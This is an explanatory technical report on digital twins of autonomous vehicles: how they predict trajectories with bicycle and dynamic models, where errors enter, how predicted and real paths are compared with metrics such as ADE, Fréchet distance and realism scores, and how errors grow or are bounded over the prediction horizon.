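# Digital twins as predictors of real vehicle trajectories: how fidelity is measured and what errors remain

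## What a vehicle's digital twin is and how it predicts a path

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical object, updated with data from that object as it changes. The twin of an autonomous vehicle represents a single car, shuttle or truck, and often the roads around it. Engineers use it to predict the vehicle's trajectory, which is its position, heading and speed over time. A path is only the line the vehicle follows along the ground, without the timing. Engineers may make the prediction weeks before a drive, to find out whether new driving software would cause a collision, or a fraction of a second ahead, so that the vehicle can steer in time. Fidelity is how accurately the model reproduces chosen properties of the real vehicle. The fidelity needed depends on the purpose, and a twin that is accurate enough for parking may be too inaccurate for an emergency swerve.

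The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA, according to the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024). NASA envisioned a simulation that would use sensor readings and fleet history to mirror the life of one flying craft. The academies define a digital twin as a model that is continually updated with data from its physical counterpart, can predict, and informs decisions. They treat two-way interaction between the model and its counterpart as central, though the model may influence the counterpart through a person who reads the prediction and acts on it.

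### Model, shadow and twin

Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, distinguish digital models, shadows and twins by which data flow automatically between the physical object and its software counterpart, a test that engineers now use widely. A digital model exchanges no data with its object automatically. Pfeiffer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a car's computer-aided design drawing. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends none back, as when a dashboard shows the car's speed and mileage. A digital twin has automatic flow both ways, so a change in the software object also changes the physical one. Kritzinger and colleagues found many models and shadows in the manufacturing literature but few twins.

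Vehicle researchers also use the term loosely. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, note that researchers often call any virtual replica of a driving environment a digital twin. According to *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024), which illustrates its definitions with a small robot car, a supposed twin is often a digital shadow. Pfeiffer, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Modeling Languages for Automotive Digital Twins*, report that the car industry has no common understanding of the term either. The 96 people who responded to their questionnaire, all from one German research project, considered twins most useful once a vehicle is on the road, as a record of how people actually use it.

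Readers learn little about an experiment from the label "digital twin" alone. It is more useful to know what the researchers synchronised, which could be the vehicle's position a hundred times a second, its tyre parameters once at the start, or nothing after they had built the 3D model. This report uses "twin" as the researchers in each study did and notes what they synchronised.

### One prediction, step by step

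The prediction itself works in much the same way whatever the label. A program moves the virtual vehicle forward in many small steps of time:

1. Start from a state: position x and y, heading ψ and speed v. These values come from the real vehicle's sensors or from a written test scenario.
2. Read the commands for the next instant, in the simplest case the steering angle δ of the front wheels and the acceleration a.
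3. Use a motion model to work out how fast each part of the state changes under those commands.
4. Multiply these rates by the length of the step and add the results to the old state, which gives the new state.
5. Repeat from the new state until the horizon, the time at which the prediction ends.

Unless new measurements arrive on the way, every step builds on the last predicted state, errors included.

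The simplest motion model in common use is the kinematic bicycle model. As *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) sets out, it merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel, neglects pitch and roll, and assumes that the tyres do not slip sideways. If x and y mark the middle of the rear axle and L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), the model is:

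dx/dt = v cos ψ,  dy/dt = v sin ψ,  dψ/dt = (v/L) tan δ,  dv/dt = a

The first two equations describe the car's motion in the direction it points. The third gives its turning rate, which increases with speed and steering. None of them includes forces. In *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues track the centre of mass instead of the rear axle. The direction of travel is then the heading plus a small angle β, where tan β equals tan δ times the share of the wheelbase that lies behind the centre of mass. This model has only two parameters for engineers to measure, both lengths.

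For a car with a 3 m wheelbase travelling at a steady 10 m/s with its front wheels turned by 2°, the third equation gives a turn of 6.7° per second. With steps of 0.1 s, the first step moves the car 1 m forward and turns it by 0.67°. After twenty steps, at a horizon of 2 s, the model puts the car 19.8 m ahead and 2.2 m to the side. An exact solution of the same equations gives 2.3 m to the side, so the step length alone causes an error of about 10 cm. Kong and colleagues found that coarser steps made the kinematic model more accurate for a real Hyundai. The coarser steps widened the predicted turn, and the real car also turned wide because its front tyres slipped.

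At very low speed, the idealisation adds almost no error to the predicted turning motion. Pan, Tian and Song (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics*, compared the formula's turning rate with the one measured on a production electric sedan during parking and obtained a coefficient of determination of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. They had more difficulty modelling the delayed response of motors and brakes, the slow creep of an electric drivetrain, and the brakes' hold on the car at standstill.

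A dynamic model brings in forces. A tyre produces sideways force only when it slips, meaning it rolls in a direction slightly different from the one it points in. For small slip angles α, the force is roughly F = C·α, where C is the cornering stiffness. Dividing the sideways forces by the car's mass gives its sideways acceleration, and dividing the imbalance between front and rear forces by the moment of inertia gives the change in turning rate. All these parameters need measuring. Rapp (2025), in *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle*, measured them on a 1:10 scale car without a test bench. He weighed the car, hung it from two cords and timed its oscillation to find the moment of inertia, and filmed it from above as it drove in circles to find the cornering stiffness.

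More detailed models add load transfer, the shift of weight onto the front wheels in braking and onto the outer wheels in a bend, which changes the grip of each tyre. They may also add actuator delay. In a simple version, the actual steering angle closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the commanded angle at each step. However, Kong and colleagues point out that tyre models based on slip angle break down near standstill because the slip-angle formula divides by speed, which makes them awkward to use in stop-and-go traffic.

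A learned model replaces some or all of the equations in step 3 with a neural network fitted to recorded drives, leaving the other four steps unchanged. Pan and colleagues' network, fitted to data from 16 field tests, outputs the rate of change of the speed and a small correction to the kinematic turning rate, and the program adds these up every 10 ms. Separate fitted models convert each command into the motor torque, brake pressure or steering angle that the car delivers. In *CAPE* (2026), the network instead estimates tyre, drivetrain and actuator parameters, and physics equations compute the motion.

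### Three uses, open loop and closed loop

Engineers put this procedure to three uses, and the main difference between them is where the commands in step 2 come from.

In open-loop replay, the model receives recorded commands, and no driving software reacts to anything. Kong and colleagues drove their Hyundai around a winding test track and recorded its steering and acceleration. They then repeatedly started the model from measured states, fed it the recorded steering and acceleration, and compared the predicted positions with the measured ones.

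When driving software is tested before release, the software itself produces the commands. *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*, by Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues at Tallinn University of Technology, describes a virtual copy of their campus shuttle that runs in a driving simulator and has the same sensor layout as the real one. The simulator sends artificial sensor data to Autoware, an open-source driving program. Autoware returns driving commands, the virtual shuttle moves, and the next sensor data reflect its new position. Such a run is closed-loop because each action changes the next input.

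The last use is on-board prediction while the vehicle moves. Rapp's small car gets a new position from its camera only every 35 ms but needs one every 5 ms for control, so a dynamic model fills the gap with seven predicted steps. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing a prediction against a measurement, corrects the speed and turning rate. Kong and colleagues used a kinematic model to predict 1.6 s ahead. Every 100 ms, their controller used new measurements to search for the best sequence of commands over that horizon, then applied only the first command.

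A mismatch in an open-loop replay is fairly easy to trace because it can come from little besides the motion model, the starting state or the recorded measurements. In a closed-loop run, a small position error changes what the software senses, which changes its next command and therefore the car's next position. Pan and colleagues warn that a model accurate one step ahead can still fail once a controller reacts to its outputs. Feedback can also hide a fault. For example, a lane-keeping controller will steer a virtual car back to the middle of the lane, so the final path may look right even though the tyre parameters are wrong.

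Research on driving software uses "open loop" in another sense. As *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, the software receives recorded scenes and proposes a trajectory, which researchers often score against the recorded one, and the proposal does not affect what comes next. This test does not require a twin to move, so a good score is no evidence about a motion model. It is also imperfect evidence about driving. One reason, given in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that the software meets only situations an expert driver steered into, never the ones its own mistakes would create. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores from NAVSIM, a benchmark that looks four seconds ahead, with closed-loop scores on simulated routes several minutes long. The correlation was strong, at 0.90, but deviations that were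 harmless over four seconds could grow over a whole route, for instance when a car lost enough time to miss a green light.

### Simulated, mixed and real test runs

Closed-loop tests also differ in how much of the set-up is real. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built the four common arrangements around one small car with a camera and a depth sensor.

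| Type of run | What the driving software senses | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A simulated vehicle |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | The real vehicle |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual objects added | The real vehicle |
| Real-world run | Real sensor data | The real vehicle |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop run, the simulator renders what the car would see, the driving software turns that picture into commands, and the real car carries them out on an indoor track. Cameras around the track measure the car's position 100 times a second, and the simulator moves its virtual car to that position before it renders the next picture. In mixed reality, the simulator renders only the added objects, such as an obstacle, and a program blends them into the real camera image. For depth data, the program keeps the closer of the real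 and virtual surfaces at each pixel.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call the simulated car a digital twin throughout, but what they synchronise varies between arrangements. In the software-in-the-loop runs, the real and virtual cars exchange no live data, so the virtual car is a digital model by Kritzinger's definition. In the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality runs, data flow both ways, but the real car supplies the motion and the simulator has no trajectory to predict. Good agreement between these runs and a real-world run is therefore no evidence for the simulator's motion model, which only the software-in-the-loop runs test.

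The same idea works at full size. In *From Code to Road* (2026), a real test vehicle on a test bench replaces the vehicle model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies and also list model-in-the-loop tests, where even the driving logic is a computational model, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, where a physical part such as a control unit works on simulated inputs. Usage of these names varies, and they caution that a reader cannot tell from any of the labels exactly which components are real.

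### Where error enters

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. For a predicted trajectory, it can open at six points.

The twin predicts a path from a measured starting state, so errors in that measurement carry into the prediction. The Hyundai's satellite system measured position with a standard deviation of 2 cm in its best mode and 40 cm in a weaker one, and heading with a standard deviation of 0.1°. A heading error of 0.1° alone shifts the predicted position by 17 cm after 100 m of straight driving.

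The predicted path also depends on commands and their delays. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes 0.1 s later than its twin stops 2 m further on. *From Code to Road* lists in-vehicle network delays, software task scheduling and actuator response among the causes of such lags, which add up around a closed loop. Some inputs occur without a command. In the sedan that Pan and colleagues studied, the chassis electronics applied brake pressure automatically to hold the car at a standstill.

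The vehicle dynamics model may omit an effect that matters at a given speed, or use the wrong mass or tyre stiffness. When Kong and colleagues drove their car along a wavy course at 15 m/s, it took every turn wider than the kinematic model in its controller predicted.

Cornering stiffness depends on both the tyre and the road surface. Rapp could measure the stiffness once because his car always drives on the same floor. For a road car, a value measured on dry asphalt is wrong in the rain until a new measurement corrects it. Rapp's filter gives the measured turning rate a high weight partly to compensate for such changes.

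Sensors supply the starting state, and in a closed-loop run they also affect the commands. If the software recognises an obstacle half a second later in a real camera image than in a simulated one, the real vehicle brakes later than its twin, and their trajectories diverge even if the motion model is perfect.

The behaviour of other road users is the last source, and it also acts through the driving software. Many simulators replay the recorded movements of surrounding traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) does this to keep the traffic realistic, but acknowledges the drawback that the other vehicles do not react to the one under test. If the virtual car brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind it keeps to its recorded course and can run into it, although a human driver would have slowed down. *AETHER* (2026) found that tests with replayed traffic systematically attribute such collisions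 to the driving software.

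## How a predicted path is compared with a real one

A twin's prediction and the recording of the real drive are both lists of positions, headings and speeds, with one entry per time step. Engineers reduce the two lists to a few numbers that express how far apart they are. Every way of doing this discards some information, so the ranking of two twins can depend on the measure used.

In an invented example, a real car drives straight for 5 s at 20 m/s along the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide. The car is 1.9 m wide, so it has 0.8 m to spare on each side. Twin A reproduces the drive exactly but 0.2 s late, so it is always 4 m behind the real car. Twin B has no delay but drifts sideways at a constant rate, from 0 m at the start to 1.0 m at the end. Its side reaches the lane marking after 4 s and finishes 0.2 m beyond it. Each trajectory has 51 positions, one every 0.1 s.

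### Distance at equal times

The simplest measures compare the two cars at the same instant. If the real car is at (x, y) at time step t and the twin is at (x̂, ŷ), the distance between them is

d(t) = √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²)

Over T time steps, engineers summarise these distances in three ways:

- average displacement error: ADE = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T)) / T
- final displacement error: FDE = d(T)
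- root-mean-square error: RMSE = √((d(1)² + d(2)² + … + d(T)²) / T)

Twin A's ADE, FDE and RMSE are all 4 m. Twin B's are 0.5 m, 1.0 m and 0.58 m respectively. Twin B is far better by these measures, although only twin B left its lane.

An average can hide a short, large error. If a twin is 3 m off at one time step out of 50 and exact at the rest, its ADE is 6 cm. RMSE gives large errors more weight because it squares them, so the RMSE of the same run is 42 cm. The two are equal only when the size of the error is constant, as with twin A, and a wide gap between them suggests that the error is concentrated in part of the run. FDE measures only the error at the last time step, so a twin that swerves out of its lane and returns to the real path by then has an FDE of zero. None of the three measures shows the direction of the error.

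### Across the road and along it

Direction enters when engineers split the error along the real car's heading ψ:

longitudinal error = (x̂ − x) cos ψ + (ŷ − y) sin ψ
lateral error = −(x̂ − x) sin ψ + (ŷ − y) cos ψ

Twin A has a longitudinal error of −4 m and no lateral error. Twin B has no longitudinal error, but its lateral error grows to 1.0 m. Twin A therefore predicts accurately whether the car stays in its lane, while twin B is too inaccurate to use for this. The reverse is true for predicting whether the car stops in time. The real car is 4 m ahead of where twin A predicts, so twin A can predict a near miss when the real car would collide, which is called a false pass.

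In a bend, an error along the road also produces some lateral error. If twin A follows a curve of 50 m radius exactly, but 4 m behind, the formula gives it a lateral error of 16 cm, because the real car's heading has already turned. Engineers who care only about the line on the road can instead measure the distance from the twin to the nearest point of the real path, which is zero here but does not measure timing errors.

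Engineers can also estimate a delay and remove it by shifting one recording in time until the remaining error is smallest. They then report the shift and the remaining error separately, which for twin A would be 0.2 s and 0 m. This is sensible if the delay comes from two recorders whose clocks disagree. If it comes from brakes that respond faster in the real car than in the twin, the shift hides the fault that the comparison should reveal.

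### Comparing the shape of two paths

The Fréchet distance compares two curves without requiring equal times. A common illustration has a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other. Each may change speed or stop, but neither may go back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that allows both to reach the end. Written out for curves P and Q, it is

F(P, Q) = inf over α, β of max over s of |P(α(s)) − Q(β(s))|

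where α and β are the two walkers' schedules, each running from the start of its curve to the end. The result is a largest gap, so it suits cases in which a limit must hold everywhere, such as clearance from a wall. It is silent about whether the curves were that far apart for an instant or for the whole drive, and about speed.

The walkers must start together and finish together, so the result also depends on where the engineers cut the curves. If they cut both recordings to the same 5 s, the real path runs from 0 to 100 m along the road and twin A's from −4 to 96 m. The ends are 4 m apart, so the Fréchet distance is 4 m. If they instead cut both between the same two lines across the road, 100 m apart, and let twin A's recording run 0.2 s longer, the two paths are identical and the distance is zero. Twin B's distance is 1.0 m either way. Which twin has the smaller distance therefore depends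 on the cut, and a Fréchet distance means little unless the engineers also state how they cut the curves.

### Aligning two recordings that differ in timing

A method between these extremes pairs moments when the two vehicles were in similar states and records those it cannot pair. In *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm that biologists use to align DNA sequences. They needed it because they had started a real lift by hand and its simulator automatically, so identical movements appeared at slightly different times.

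The method treats each recording as a series of snapshots taken at the same interval. For every quantity in a snapshot, the engineers set a tolerance m. Two values a and b then receive a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / m if |a − b| is below m, and 0 otherwise

The program searches for the pairing of snapshots that gives the highest total while always moving forward in time. It may leave gaps, which are runs of unpaired snapshots, but these lower the total. The settings that Muñoz and colleagues recommend deduct 1 point for starting a gap and 0.1 for each further snapshot in it. This favours one long gap, which an engineer can read as a delay or a missing movement, over many scattered ones. The program also gives little weight to stretches in which nothing happens, because two machines at rest always match and these stretches would otherwise dominate the total.

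The output is the share of matched snapshots, together with the average and Fréchet distances between the matched ones. The distances can't be interpreted without the share, because they exclude any snapshots the program cannot match. When Muñoz and colleagues inserted false movements into a lift recording, the share fell from 94% to 75%, but both distances stayed the same. When they replaced the recording with random noise, the share fell to 22%, while the Fréchet distance rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 m/s². They regard a share below about 90% as a failure, although they leave the exact threshold to the user.

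Dynamic time warping, an older method, does not allow gaps. It stretches and compresses the recordings until every snapshot has a partner, so the share of matched snapshots is always 100%. In the lift data, it paired one snapshot with 28% of the other recording. Such pairings hide movements that are missing from the twin.

The weak point of alignment is the tolerance, which Muñoz and colleagues set at two to three times the accuracy of the measuring instrument. In a test with a Lego car, for which they generated the "physical" recording artificially, they made the car faster for part of the run. The difference was within the tolerance and did not affect the alignment. In the invented example, satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm gives a tolerance of about 6 cm. The program then matches 96% of twin A's snapshots, with a few left over at the ends, but only 6% of twin B's. With positioning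 accurate to 40 cm, the tolerance is 1.2 m and all of twin B's snapshots match, a higher share than twin A reached with the more accurate positioning.

### Comparing distributions instead of single runs

Some measures drop the pairing of moments altogether. Engineers collect every speed that the real car drove and every speed that the twin drove, and compare the two distributions. They can do the same with the gap to the vehicle ahead. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values of one distribution must shift to produce the other. For speeds it is

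W = ∫ |F(v) − G(v)| dv

where F(v) and G(v) are the shares of time that the real car and the twin spend below speed v. A twin that is always 1 m/s too fast scores 1 m/s. Twins A and B both score practically zero, since both drive at 20 m/s throughout.

A speed distribution does not show the order in which a car drove at different speeds. If a real car drives for 20 s at 20 m/s and then for 20 s at 10 m/s, and its twin does the reverse, their speed distributions are identical, but halfway through the run they are 200 m apart.

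Comparing distributions is better when the real drive could reasonably have gone differently. A driver waiting to turn may take a gap in the traffic or let it pass, and the recording contains only one of these outcomes. A twin that predicts the other has a large average displacement error (ADE) even if it models drivers well. Researchers sometimes have the model predict several trajectories and score only the one closest to the recording, which gives a figure called minADE. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a joint version that scores the predictions for several road users together. Taking the minimum rewards a model for one good guess among many bad ones. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), who work on a twin of British airspace, suggest in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* checking how often the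 set of predicted trajectories includes the real one.

The best-known test of this type comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, asked how probable a recorded drive is according to a simulator. The test concerns all road users in a scene, including the autonomous vehicle, and works as follows:

1. The model receives a map and about 1 s of recorded movement, and simulates the next 8 s 32 times.
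2. A program extracts nine quantities for each road user: speed, acceleration, turning rate and its rate of change, distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision, distance to the road edge, and departures from the road.
3. For each quantity, it builds a histogram from the 32 runs and looks up the probability p(t) that the histogram assigns to the recorded value at each time step.
4. It averages these over time on a logarithmic scale: m = exp((log p(1) + … + log p(T)) / T).
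5. The final score is a weighted average of the nine values of m. In the 2023 version, collisions and road departures count double.

The current version, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes, also includes running red lights.

A perfect prediction does not score 1 on this scale. Montali and colleagues entered 32 exact copies of the recorded future, which have an ADE of zero, and obtained 0.722. Cornelisse explains in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that this happens because the histogram pools values from the whole run. If a car accelerates evenly through ten histogram bins, each recorded speed gets a probability of only 0.1, even with a perfect copy. Waymo has since changed how it calculates several of the quantities, so scores from different years are not comparable.

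This score and ADE can rank models differently. The winning entry in the 2023 competition scored 0.645, ahead of an entry that scored 0.608, but its ADE was worse, at 3.9 m against 2.1 m. The pattern persists in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which lists two traffic models with realism scores of about 0.76 and an ADE of about 4 m. Such models produce plausible traffic, but they do not predict a particular car's position to within a metre.

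A high score also does not imply safe driving or sensible reactions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, had a higher collision rate than its competitors. Cornelisse found that further collisions in a run do not affect the score after the first one. Removing every collision and road departure from the recorded trajectories lowered their score to 0.72, because the recordings themselves contain such events, mostly through labelling errors. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) adds that most benchmarks do not test how other vehicles respond when the autonomous vehicle leaves its recorded trajectory, a situation that closed-loop tests create.

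The table collects the results for the two invented twins.

| Measure | Twin A (0.2 s late) | Twin B (drifts to 1.0 m) | Better twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 4.0 m | 0.5 m | B |
| FDE | 4.0 m | 1.0 m | B |
| RMSE | 4.0 m | 0.58 m | B |
| Largest longitudinal error | 4.0 m | 0 m | B |
| Largest lateral error | 0 m | 1.0 m | A |
| Fréchet distance, same 5 s | 4.0 m | 1.0 m | B |
| Fréchet distance, same 100 m of road | 0 m | 1.0 m | A |
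| Matched snapshots, 6 cm tolerance | 96% | 6% | A |
| Matched snapshots, 1.2 m tolerance | 96% | 100% | B |
| Speed distribution | no difference | no difference | neither |

When several measures are merged into one figure, as in the realism score of the self-driving truck developer Waabi, the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted.

### Errors in the reference and differences between real runs

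All these measures treat the recording of the real drive as the truth, but the recording has errors too. Outdoor recordings usually come from satellite positioning. In its weaker mode, the Hyundai's satellite system has a standard deviation of 40 cm. If that applies to each axis and the errors are random, a perfect twin would have an average ADE of about 50 cm against the recording, the same as twin B has against the truth. In the system's best mode, the figure would be 2.5 cm.

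Other errors come from how the sensors are installed. When a car leans by 3° in a bend, a roof antenna 1.5 m above its roll axis moves about 8 cm to the side, which a flat model of the car leaves out. Indoors, a mistake in calibrating the motion-capture cameras or in the assumed position of a marker on the car shifts the whole recorded path. At 20 m/s, a time stamp that is wrong by 10 ms shifts the recorded position by 20 cm along the road. If engineers tune a twin to the same recordings, it can fit these errors too, so it may be further from the car's true path than from the recorded one.

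Even with perfect instruments, two real drives of the same route differ because of wind, tyre temperature, battery state and small variations in the commands. A gap between the twin and a real run is therefore hard to interpret until engineers know how far apart two real runs are. For example, if the car's sideways position at some point in a bend varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 cm, two real runs typically differ by 14 cm. A twin that predicts the exact average typically differs from a single run by 10 cm, which is less than the gap between two real runs. No improvement to the twin can reduce this 10 cm error unless the twin receives the causes of the variation as inputs.

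Repeated runs can reveal a constant error smaller than the spread between real runs. If a twin always places the car 8 cm too far to the left, a single run cannot show it, but ten runs can, because they fix the real car's average position to about 3 cm. Muñoz and colleagues ran one lift journey ten times for a similar reason. The ten runs matched the simulator at 92% of snapshots on average, compared with 94% for the run they analysed in most detail.

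Averages over runs are misleading when real outcomes fall into separate groups. If a car stops at an amber light in half of the runs and drives through in the other half, the average trajectory ends somewhere in the middle of the junction, where no car stopped. Engineers then have to compare how often each outcome occurs, and compare trajectories only within each group.

### Horizon, speed and manoeuvre

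An accuracy figure such as "the twin is accurate to 0.5 m" is incomplete without the prediction horizon. Twin B, whose drift corresponds to a heading error of about 0.6°, has an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.1 m over 1 s, 0.5 m over 5 s and 1.0 m over 10 s.

Speed also affects the measured error. Twin A's delay of 0.2 s produces a 4 m error at 20 m/s, 1 m at 5 m/s, and none when the car is stationary. Stationary periods therefore lower the average error without any improvement in the model. If the recording of twin B began with 15 s of waiting at a red light, its ADE would fall from 0.5 m to about 0.13 m.

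The manoeuvre determines which parts of the model the comparison tests. Twin A's delay causes no lateral error on a straight road, but it causes an error of 20 cm in a lane change with a sideways speed of 1 m/s. A straight drive also barely tests cornering stiffness, because the tyres produce hardly any sideways force. Muñoz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared a cheap robotic arm with a model of the required movement. At tolerances of 2° to 3°, about 91% of snapshots matched during slow, simple moves, and about 78% matched when the arm moved several joints quickly at once.

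A usable statement would therefore be "an ADE of 0.5 m and a largest lateral error of 1.0 m, over 5 s, at a steady 20 m/s on a straight road", together with the accuracy of the reference and the number of runs. Whether that error is small enough depends on the purpose. In Keane and colleagues' framework, the choice of measure also depends on the purpose.

### What published studies measure

Few studies of simulated driving report how far the simulated path is from the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and recorded how each evaluated the difference between simulation and reality. Most of them, 132, compared simulated results with real ones directly or in matched conditions. Speed was the most common measure for comparing driving behaviour, used in 36 studies. Fifteen studies reported ADE, FDE, RMSE or a similar trajectory error, and 13 reported a point-by-point distance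 between paths. One study did both, so 27 of the 235, or 11%, reported at least one of these. Another 23 reported no measure.

The share is low partly because many of the studies concern camera images or the realism of traffic and do not predict a vehicle's path. But even among the 136 studies whose set-up included steering, braking or vehicle dynamics, only 58 used a real vehicle as a reference. Readers can rarely recalculate the results with another measure, because 188 of the 235 studies released no data, code or other material.

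Lambertenghi and colleagues also counted how many studies combined measures of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Sixty-one used at least two of these four kinds of measure, and only three used all four. They caution that reporting several measures does not show that they are connected. A simulated picture may become more realistic without changing how the car drives, and a small timing error can reverse the result of a test in which the car only just stops in time.

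They conclude that a smaller gap does not by itself make a test result credible. They say researchers should first state which decision the simulation is meant to support, under which conditions, and what reference it is compared with. They recommend running the same driving software through matching real and simulated scenarios, allowing for differences in timing and between repeated runs, and publishing how often the two disagree on whether the software passes. They also recommend counting false passes separately from false alarms, and routine scenarios separately from those close to the limit.

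## Theory: how small errors grow and what can be bounded

An accuracy figure needs a time horizon because prediction errors grow with time, at a rate that simple geometry gives. For example, a car drives along a straight motorway at v = 25 m/s (90 km/h). Its twin starts from the same point, runs open loop (without new measurements) and is wrong in only one respect.

### Open-loop growth at 25 m/s

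If the twin's heading is wrong by a constant angle θ, a fraction sin θ of every metre it travels goes sideways. For small angles in radians, sin θ is practically equal to θ, so

lateral error = v·t·θ

One degree is 0.0175 radians, which gives 1.3 m after 3 s. If the heading is right at the start but the twin turns too fast by a constant rate r, the heading error grows as r·t and the sideways speed as v·r·t. Adding up that speed over time gives

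lateral error = ½·v·r·t²

The same reasoning applies along the road, where a constant speed error adds up linearly and a constant acceleration error quadratically.

| Error in the twin | Growth | After 1 s | After 3 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading, 1° | linear | 0.4 m sideways | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| Turning rate, 0.5° per second | quadratic | 0.1 m sideways | 1.0 m | 2.7 m |
| Speed, 0.5 m/s | linear | 0.5 m along the road | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |
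| Acceleration, 0.2 m/s² | quadratic | 0.1 m along the road | 0.9 m | 2.5 m |

After one second, the quadratic errors are much smaller than the linear ones. After five seconds, the acceleration error is as large as the speed error, and the turning-rate error is larger than the heading error. If a car has 0.8 m to spare on each side of its lane, the heading error uses up that margin in 1.8 s and the turning-rate error in 2.7 s.

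By the bicycle model's turning equation, an error of only 0.06° at the front wheels causes a turning-rate error of this size in a vehicle with a 3 m wheelbase travelling at 25 m/s. At that speed, the same turning-rate error corresponds to 0.22 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is the error a twin makes if it overestimates the sideways acceleration in a 3 m/s² bend by about 7%.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel for a while. If the twin's heading starts 1° too far to the left and its turning rate is 0.5° per second too far to the right, the twin is 0.44 m to the left of the real car after 2 s, but its final displacement error over a 4 s horizon is zero. After 5 s it is 0.55 m to the right.

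Random errors grow more slowly than constant ones. If the turning-rate error takes a new random value every 0.1 s, with a standard deviation of 0.5° per second, the lateral error after 3 s has a standard deviation of about 0.2 m, a fifth of the lateral error that a constant 0.5° per second causes. A small bias in the steering therefore deserves more attention than a noisy signal.

Learned motion models have no such tidy formulas, and researchers use a general bound instead. Let g be the largest error the model makes in one step, and λ the largest factor by which one step can enlarge a difference that already exists. If e(0) is the starting error, then after h steps

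e(h) ≤ λ^h·e(0) + g·(λ^h − 1)/(λ − 1)

and for λ = 1 the second term is simply h·g. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned prediction models, gives a proof, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits the analysis to Asadi and colleagues (2018). The factor λ matters far more than g. With an error of 1 cm per 0.1 s step and a perfect start, the bound after 10 s is 1 m for λ = 1, 26 m for λ = 1.05 and 0.2 m for λ = 0.95. As *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) points out, the error can grow exponentially when λ is above 1 and levels off when it is below.

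For a car, the general bound can be too loose to be useful. At 25 m/s, a heading error of 1 radian produces 2.5 m of lateral error in one 0.1 s step. Combining metres and radians in one distance without weighting them gives a λ of about 2.9, and over 3 s the bound then allows an initial error to grow more than ten trillion times. The exact formulas above show growth with the square of time at worst. Expressing heading error as the sideways offset it would cause over the 75 m that the car covers in 3 s removes most of the discrepancy, reducing λ to about 1.017 and the growth over the horizon to a factor of 1.6. An error bound that mixes metres and radians is hard to interpret without knowing their relative weights.

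Error growth starts over with each new measurement. *A Query-Driven Communication-Efficient Digital Twins Design for Autonomous Driving* (2026) splits a twin's error about surrounding road users into a fixed part, caused by data compression, and a part that accumulates over the frames since the last update.

### What feedback limits

In a closed loop, a path-following controller measures the car's sideways offset e from its intended path and steers against it. In a simple version, it requests a sideways acceleration of −k₁·e − k₂·(de/dt), where k₁ and k₂ are its gains. If the real car has a turning-rate error r that its twin lacks, the offset follows

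d²e/dt² + k₂·(de/dt) + k₁·e = v·r

The offset stops growing when k₁·e equals v·r. With gains of k₁ = 1 per second squared and k₂ = 2 per second, the error of 0.5° per second leads to an offset that settles at 0.22 m. Doubling k₁ halves this offset. Without feedback, the offset reaches 2.7 m after 5 s and is still growing. If the only error is an initial heading that is 1° off, the car drifts at most 0.16 m to the side, which happens after 1 s, and is within 2 cm of the path after 5 s. In terms of the general bound, the controller brings λ below 1.

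*Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a full trajectory-tracking controller. The tracking error enters a bounded region in finite time and stays there, and the region's size depends on the disturbance divided by the controller's gain. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability because it relies on error bounds for a learned part of the model.

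Feedback acts on sensor readings, so it can't remove every error in the sensors themselves. With the gains above, a heading sensor that reads 0.1° wrong holds the car about 9 cm off its path indefinitely. A controller that also adds up past offsets would remove this constant error, but no controller can remove an error in the measured position. Steering also can't correct timing errors. If the speed sensor reads 0.5 m/s too low, the car gains 1.5 m on its twin every 3 s, even when it follows the path perfectly.

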